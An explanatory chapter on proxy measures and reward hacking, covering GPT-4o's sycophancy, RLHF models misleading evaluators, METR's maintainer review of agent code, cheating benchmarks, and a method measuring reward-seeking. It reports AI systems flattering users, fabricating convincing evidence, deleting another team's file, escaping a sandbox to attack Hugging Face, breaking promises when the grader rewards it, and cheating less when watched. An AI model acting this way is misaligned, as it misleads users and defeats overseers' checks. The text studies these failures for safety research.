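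*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap persisted among 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. The study compared the values each person professed, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.30 for posts by accounts the person followed, but −0.15 for posts the ranking was more likely to promote. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a second study found a slight match for Republicans (0.04).

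Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats slightly conflicted with their values. Many replies are arguments, and according to Twitter's published code, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who often argues with a kind of post may therefore see more of it. This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events, the figures on individual engagement came from 149 people, and nobody has yet tested the mechanism by changing the weights.

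### Chatbots: approval as a stand-in for help

ChatGPT users can rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI added data from these ratings to the rewards it used to train an update of its GPT-4o model. The company wanted more helpful answers, but the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

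OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who tried the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the impressions of a few testers and launched the update.

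The update reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked good when tested separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The account gives no figures and doesn't describe a version trained without that data, so the size of its effect is unknown. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the rewards used in training didn't match them.

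Timing may also be part of the problem, though OpenAI doesn't discuss it. People press the thumbs-up button when they read an answer. If the model encourages someone to quit a job in anger, that person will not find out for weeks whether the advice was good, and by then the approval is already in the training data.

OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. The company still treated user feedback as important evidence but accepted responsibility for interpreting it correctly.

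### Evaluators who approved of wrong answers

The GPT-4o update pleased people who were judging answers to their own questions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already asked whether training on approval could also mislead people who were trying hard to judge correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they trained small language models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program.

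The researchers used two reward models for the story questions, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of this task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how their evaluators checked code. They paid 35 people to judge story answers in three minutes each and 10 students to judge programs in ten minutes each. Correctness barely changed after training, but evaluators approved more answers and made more mistakes in judging them.

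| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators were diligent. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often.

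Newer work has seriously weakened the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training setup cut the stories so short that another language model judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to answer them correctly. The reward model received none of the story text, so it couldn't identify correct answers either. That left little to reward except a persuasive argument. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

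Using only the general reward, Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the hacking did not return, even though accuracy stayed near chance. Restoring the stories therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but it can't be the only reason the hacking disappeared.

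Wen's team replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argue that truncated text is common in widely used training software, and that withholding the story imitates human judges who don't have time to read a long document. The second point has some merit, since busy judges do approve things they haven't checked. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. Its story results are better read as evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the judge has the information needed to be right.

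The programming results have held up better. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat either study with human evaluators, and the original programming study had only ten evaluators, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. They don't dispute the general risk, and they note that optimising for feedback from users rather than paid judges has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

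### What the targets had in common

Developers can collect huge amounts of data on cost, clicks and thumbs-ups without having to ask for it. It takes extra work to find out whether a patient is sick, whether a reader is glad to have seen a post, or whether a piece of advice was sound. Developers had sensible reasons to start with the measures that were easier to collect, and each one carries information about the benefit. Baker's model of employee incentives describes the same situation, in which the actions that most improve a measure differ somewhat from those that most improve the benefit.

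Averages helped hide the difference between the target and the benefit. Predicted costs matched actual costs for both Black and white patients. Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, and ChatGPT users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. The failures appeared when people compared equally sick patients, looked at political tweets separately, or talked to the model long enough to notice its manner. Each of these checks used a second measure that the system had not been trained to increase.

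The systems went wrong in different ways, however. The health care software accurately predicted the wrong quantity, and would have done so even without strong optimization. The thumbs data became harmful when OpenAI trained a model to earn approval. Both problems may have occurred on Twitter, because engagement was an imperfect measure from the start and authors can learn to write posts that provoke it. Replacing the target was enough to remove most of the measured disparity in the manufacturer's health data, where patients don't change their illnesses in response to a score. A social network that switched to surveys would have to keep checking whether authors had learned to write posts that do well in them.

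### Whose benefit counts

Whether one target is better than another depends on whose interests it is meant to serve. The health care programme was partly meant to save money, so predicting cost was a defensible choice for whoever was paying. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce total costs, which suggests that cost was a questionable target even for the payer. But the index they built with the manufacturer still combined cost with health, and somebody had to decide how much weight to give each, because the weights can't be derived from patient records.

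A single social media user has conflicting interests, wanting one feed while arguing late at night and another when answering a survey the next morning. Survey answers are often the better guide to what someone would endorse on reflection, but they can also be self-flattering. Even honest answers leave out the interests of other people. Many users sincerely want to read attacks on their political opponents, who might reasonably object. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they added a judgement about what is good for society that was not in any user's ratings. Epstein and colleagues leave open whether a ranking should follow the values of its designers, of the average user or of each user individually.

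OpenAI faced the question on a larger scale. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". Some people in the A/B test presumably did enjoy the agreeable model, and OpenAI put its own view of what was good for them ahead of their approval when it withdrew the model. That was probably right for a model that encouraged rash decisions, but it is harder to say who should decide about a model that is merely warmer than some people like.

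Measuring the trade-offs between targets can narrow these disputes. Replacing the health predictor for total cost with the one for chronic conditions lowers the selected patients' share of all spending from 16.5% to 12.1% and raises their share of all chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%. An insurer and a patient could still prefer different targets even if they agreed on these figures.

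## Coding agents: passing tests and doing useful work

Code that passes its tests often falls short of what the people who asked for it wanted. Software still looks like an easier case than health care or social media, because anyone can run a program and see at once what it does. AI developers rely on this when they build *coding agents*, systems that read existing code, edit it and run commands on their own. Automated tests can score a huge number of the agents' attempts without human review.

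### The tests as specification

An automated test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. During reinforcement learning, a coding agent attempts each task many times. A program called a *grader* runs the tests, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Benchmarks score finished agents in much the same way. The score depends only on the tests, whatever the person requesting the code had in mind, so the test suite is the specification ψ.

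Suppose a calendar program leaves out 29 February, and a test checks that it gives the 29th as the day after 28 February 2028. An agent passes if it corrects the rule for leap years. It also passes if it pastes the corrected rule into six files, which the next programmer then has to keep consistent, or if it adds a line that handles only 2028. If it can edit the tests, it can delete this one and pass the rest.

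The agent that pasted the rule into six files fixed the calendar and left messy code, but it didn't cheat. Deleting the test would have been cheating. Researchers have built benchmarks to expose such shortcuts, including *ImpossibleBench* and Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).

### What project maintainers accept

Open-source projects have a stricter check than tests. Anyone can propose a change, called a *pull request*, but it enters the official code only if a *maintainer*, one of the people who run the project, reviews and merges it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written changes that had passed automated tests.

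METR recruited four active maintainers to review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Two maintained the machine learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests covering 95 of the problems. The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR didn't say who had written each change, though the maintainers could sometimes have guessed. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

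Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the same projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. Most of the rejected ones were probably near misses, since the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

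Even after this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, while maintainers accepted its work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, although the adjusted averages put the share closer to four in ten.

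The adjustment is rough. The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so it could easily be off by 13 points either way, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%. Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers only err by rejecting good work. If they sometimes accept bad work too, the adjusted scores overstate the models' performance. It still seems safe to conclude that there is a gap, since one appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

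The maintainers' reasons fall into three main groups, which the calendar example can illustrate:

- *Code quality*: the change works but is long-winded or ignores the project's standards, like the rule pasted into six files.
- *Breaking other code*: the change solves the problem but upsets something else, as if the new leap-year rule threw off the week numbers.
- *Core functionality*: the change doesn't properly solve the problem, like the line that covers only 2028.

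The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests despite faults in their core function. Claude 4 Opus scored clearly higher on the automated tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the extra passes had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

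METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as good enough if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their automated scores. Stylistic faults can also reduce the benefit of a change, because code quality affects the people who maintain the code. A project like scikit-learn needs changes that its maintainers can understand and alter years later, and tests of the code's current behaviour don't measure that. METR allows that standards may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code, and six copies of a rule might not be a problem for an agent.

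### Limits of the maintainer study

Each model had one attempt at each problem and got no feedback. Human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so the study compares a model's first draft with a person's finished one. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the code-quality problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It concludes that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's problems without further help.

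Some features of the study favoured the models. METR told the maintainers to overlook a lack of tests, though real projects normally require them, and it removed stray debugging files before the review. Other features may have counted against the models. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already in the official code. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one problem.

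METR also calculated a *time horizon* for each model, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the horizon was about 50 minutes by the automated tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. The exact lengths are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks take people a similar amount of time, but METR considers the finding that automated tests overstate the horizon well supported. It is much less sure whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but leaving out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, shrinks the difference to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

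The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the gap is for agents in late 2026. They do help explain an earlier result. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could then solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. If many of those solutions needed rework before a maintainer would accept them, the slowdown is slightly less surprising.

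An agent can work on the right problem and pass every test without altering any of them, yet still write code that a maintainer has good reason to send back. A company that eliminated every form of cheating by its agents would therefore still have to check whether their work was useful.

### How often agents take shortcuts

Some agents do cheat, and how often depends heavily on the model. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a reward-hacking benchmark with results for 20 models. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

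| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

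Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the task was to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. An agent did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Because the definition includes cases like this, the 62.8% figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't mean that it fakes its results in nearly two-thirds of ordinary coding jobs.

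The order near the top of the table is uncertain. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But sampling error could not plausibly account for the difference between 4% and 63%. Models that behave very differently can also have the same average over the 25 scenarios. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. In the first case, someone whose work resembled that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average suggests.

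The consequences can reach people outside the test. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published the same month. The models worked on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits on what the agent may do. They broke those limits in roughly one run in ten, based on figures in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). A monitoring program flagged the cases and may have missed some,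 so the true rate could be higher. AISI's tasks and models differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal. Gray Swan's figures fit that explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though a Flash model may not be a fair comparison. When AISI asked models about their own conduct, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

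Cheating also makes capability scores harder to trust, because the agent may have found a way around a task instead of solving it. For this reason, AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand. It also reports that cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a model believes the grader rewards

Training on tests could produce an agent that tries to do what the user asked, or one that works out what the grader rewards and does that. If the calendar test is good, both agents would correct the leap-year rule, and nobody could tell them apart from their code.

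Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, developed a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls this dependence *reward-seeking*. The grader can be a scoring program in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor watching a model at work. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests is reward hacking even if it never considers the grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

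The simplest experiment would be to mention a grader in the prompt. In one run, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But capable models often recognise a conflict between the user's request and the grader as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in a similar case and wrote code in the user's preferred style. So the researchers changed the models' beliefs through further training instead.

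They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, graders reward *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each writes comprehensions:

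grader gap = (rate when the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops) − (rate when the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions)

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 50 points toward the grader's preference. If the model followed the users' preference instead, the gap would be negative, and if it ignored both preferences, the gap would be about zero.

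The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader rewards and what somebody else wants. If they said only that graders reward comprehensions, a model might write more of them because it assumed that users wanted them too, or because it had just read a lot about comprehensions. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that the researchers also contrasted the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law.

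Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points during reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, grew from the early versions to the late ones, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

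They then tried a conflict with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

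| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only those runs would have judged it more honest than the early version. A second evaluation, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

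Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose habits they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. That version's grader gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models, each to please one particular party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified that party every time.

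It is less clear what the result means for released models. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* objects that safety training might well teach a model to put its developers' wishes first, and that a company policy on loops or quotation marks is a strange test of loyalty. The promise experiment largely answers the second objection, because a company could easily want its models to be honest. The first still stands, because the o3 experiments show that training for capability can increase reward-seeking, but not how much of it remains by the time a model is released. There are hints that some remains, since GPT-5.5, a released model, apparently chose the user's style because it thought it was in a test.

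### Why a low cheating rate can be weak evidence

Suppose a model cheats in half of the runs it classifies as judged only by tests, and never in runs it classifies as checked for cheating. If it classifies 98% of an evaluator's runs as checked, its measured cheating rate will be 1%. Another model that cheats in 1% of its runs under any conditions will get the same score. On everyday work that both models correctly classify as judged only by tests, the first would cheat in 50% of runs and the second in 1%.

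Gray Swan's result for Gemini 3.8 Flash is good evidence of a fault, because the model cheated in most of its runs even though an evaluator was looking for cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% is better news than 62.8% would be, but it could mean either that the model has little tendency to cheat or that it is good at predicting what evaluators look for. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against cheating might change only what a model predicts about the grader, and leave it just as likely to do whatever the grader rewards.

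Low exploit rates may not carry over to harder tasks either. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never exploited loopholes on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. This can happen even if a model doesn't recognize that it is being evaluated. An agent has little reason to delete a test when it can easily fix the bug, so scenarios it can manage won't show what it does when it can't fix the bug.

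Publishing the cheating rates could add to the difficulty. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that he hoped the tracker would lead AI companies to compete on safety as well as capability (carried in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). That competition would be welcome, but it would also turn the cheating rate into a target. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but developers can still write similar scenarios and train on those. A model trained on them might become more honest, or it might become better at recognising that type of test.

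### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses human evaluators instead of automated tests. AI agents attempt projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, in fields such as design and animation as well as software. The evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects that meet this standard.

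The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model it describes scored 41.3% at high effort, about twice the 21% of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 2025, agents almost never delivered acceptable work on these projects. They now do so on a large share of them, though Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short on nearly three in five.

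An agent can't score on this index by satisfying a narrow test, because someone compares the finished work with a professional's. But the client's acceptance is also only a proxy for usefulness. A client may be delighted with a new website and discover a year later that nobody can update it, a problem a maintainer might have noticed on the first day. Reviewers can also be misled, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment were. The index is valuable partly because it is slow and expensive to score, which makes it hard to train an agent on millions of the evaluators' verdicts.

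The rise to 41.3% makes it likely that maintainers would accept more from current agents than they did from the models METR studied. It doesn't show that the gap between passing tests and being accepted has narrowed, because automated scores have risen over the same period and the index has no automated score for the same projects. To measure the gap again, maintainers would need to review changes from today's agents that pass the tests, as they did in METR's study.

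## How designers can detect the gap

METR needed experienced maintainers to find out how often code that passed its tests was unfit to merge. Designers can find some gaps with far less effort, and a few before they build anything.

### Listing what the system can do

Designers can start by listing every action the system can take, with its effect on the measure and on the outcome. The table does this for the room with 10 units of dirt. It adds two actions from the earlier examples, sweeping dirt into the next room and covering dirt with a rug. The sensor reading is the number of units of dirt an automatic sensor detects on the room's floor.

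| Action | Gross score | Sensor reading | Dirt lying in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suck up 1 unit | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dump 10 units | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 unit next door | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lay a rug over 1 unit | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Sweeping and the rug both improve the sensor reading without removing any dirt from the house, which is a problem for anyone planning to reward a low reading. No row shows the same problem for the gross score, because its fault appears only when the robot combines sucking with dumping.

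Designers therefore also need to look for cycles, which are sequences of actions that return the world to an earlier state. For the small room, they can draw 11 dots, one for each possible number of units on the floor, and an arrow for each action, labeled with its points. If the points around a loop add up to more than zero, the robot can keep gaining points by repeating it. On the gross measure, the shortest such loop is one suck and one dump, which scores 1 point. On the net measure, every loop adds up to zero. A computer can run the same search on much larger diagrams.

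A real house never returns to exactly the same state, if only because the robot's battery has run down, so designers have to decide which differences to ignore. They can also miss things when they write the list, which has to include what the world does by itself, such as the reappearing targets in CoastRunners. Neither check would catch a robot that waits 90 steps before it starts cleaning, because it takes only legitimate actions and never earns points from a loop.

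### Questioning the measure

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to set out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test, and found that it had to distinguish four types of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) treats two of them, predictive and concurrent validity, as variants of one procedure. The researcher gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of whatever the test should predict, and computes the correlation. Content validity concerns whether the questions cover the subject. Construct validity is for cases where nobody has an independent measure good enough to settle whether the test measures what it should, which is often true of an AI objective such as "clean".

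Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computing. They divide construct validity into seven aspects and insist that it is always a matter of degree. Five of the aspects are especially useful for judging a vacuum's dirt count:

- *Content validity* is the extent to which the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. The dirt count leaves out how long the dirt lay on the floor and any dust the vacuum blew into the air.
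- *Convergent validity* is agreement with other, well-supported measures of the same thing. The designers could wipe a white cloth across the floor and see whether it comes up cleaner where the count is higher.
- *Discriminant validity* means that the measure doesn't follow things it has no business following. A vacuum collects more in a house with two dogs than in a tidy flat, though the floor may be no cleaner, so the count partly measures dogs.
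- *Predictive validity* is the ability to predict related facts that didn't go into the measure. If the floors are cleaner, people who walk around in white socks should have cleaner socks in the evening.
- *Consequential validity* concerns what happens once people use the measure. If they use the dirt count as a reward, the robot dumps its dirt.

Convergent evidence can mislead when the measures share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts a new arrest as a new crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, but that agreement would not show that the tools predict reoffending, since some crimes never lead to an arrest and some people who are arrested have committed no crime.

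One example of bad consequences is software that rates teachers by changes in their students' test scores. School districts used the ratings to decide who kept their jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test. The ratings were also unreliable, changing when the quality of the teaching probably hadn't. One New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

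A dirt count corrected for dogs and many other factors could do well on the first four checks during ordinary cleaning and still be a terrible reward. Only the question about consequences requires the designers to consider what a robot would do if it were trying to raise the count.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are, because few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl advised.

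### Validity in AI benchmarks

AI developers use benchmarks to decide which changes to their models count as improvements, so a benchmark with poor validity can push a whole field towards the wrong goal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the makers of language model benchmarks had addressed validity. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept 445 and recorded how each one defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

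| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

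Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of ideas whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". Almost every paper had at least one weakness.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of how well a model does such problems. It is less clearly a measure of reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do much worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. Reusing human exams has other difficulties. If an exam bans calculators, its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

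One of their eight recommendations is an *error analysis*, in which designers read the wrong answers and ask what caused them. If a model solves the problem but loses the point for putting its answer in the wrong format, the benchmark is partly measuring formatting.

The percentages describe what papers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its makers never argued that it was. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Most papers had a single main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

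### A second measure during training

Once training begins, designers can follow a *held-out measure*, a second and usually costlier measure of the outcome that they don't train the system to increase. They apply it to a sample of the system's behaviour at intervals and watch for the two measures to diverge. Suppose the designers train a robot on the gross measure while somebody counts dirt-steps in the small room:

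| What the robot has learned to do | Gross score | Dirt-steps |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 5 units and stop | 5 | 510 |
| Clean the room and stop | 10 | 45 |
| Loop four times, clean up and stop | 50 | 265 |
| Loop until time runs out | 91 | 504 |

Measured by dirt-steps, the robot was at its best when its gross score was 10, and the final version is barely better than the first. Anyone who watched only the gross score would miss this decline, because that score rose steadily. The overoptimisation curves from language model training have the same shape.

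If a measure takes a lot of time or money, designers can usually apply it to only a small sample. If a robot dumps dirt in 1% of its runs and the designers survey 50 runs, they have about a 60% chance of seeing no dumping at all. The held-out measure is also a proxy. Counting dirt-steps in one room would not reveal a robot that sweeps dirt into the next room. And each time designers use the survey to choose which version of the robot to keep, they favour versions that happen to do well in it, so over many rounds the survey becomes a target too.

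Held-out tests are an easy way to apply this idea to programming. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried them in *EvilGenie* on the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google). Each agent worked on 154 hard programming problems in a folder where it could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones.

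Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, and three were *heuristic* solutions, rough programs that work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or didn't handle an unusual case. Comparing visible and hidden results missed three of Claude's heuristic solutions, which passed every test, including the hidden ones. It also missed two of Claude's three attempts to hard-code answers on clearly stated problems, because those failed even the visible tests.

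The hidden tests came from the same suite as the visible ones, so they missed the same kinds of errors. A held-out measure is more useful if it can fail in different ways from the training measure, as a maintainer's review can.

### Doing nothing, and doing less

It also helps to compare the result with what would have happened without the system. In the dirty room, this comparison makes the looping robot look better than it is, because it ends with 504 dirt-steps instead of the 1,000 that would have accumulated with the robot off. The designers will learn more by starting it in a clean room with 10 units of dirt already in its container. Over 100 steps, it can dump and re-collect the dirt nine times, earning 90 gross points and causing 495 dirt-steps, compared with none if they leave it off.

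Doing nothing is a weak baseline for a vacuum in a dirty room. A fairer baseline is the simplest policy that does the job, cleaning once and then stopping, which results in 45 dirt-steps.

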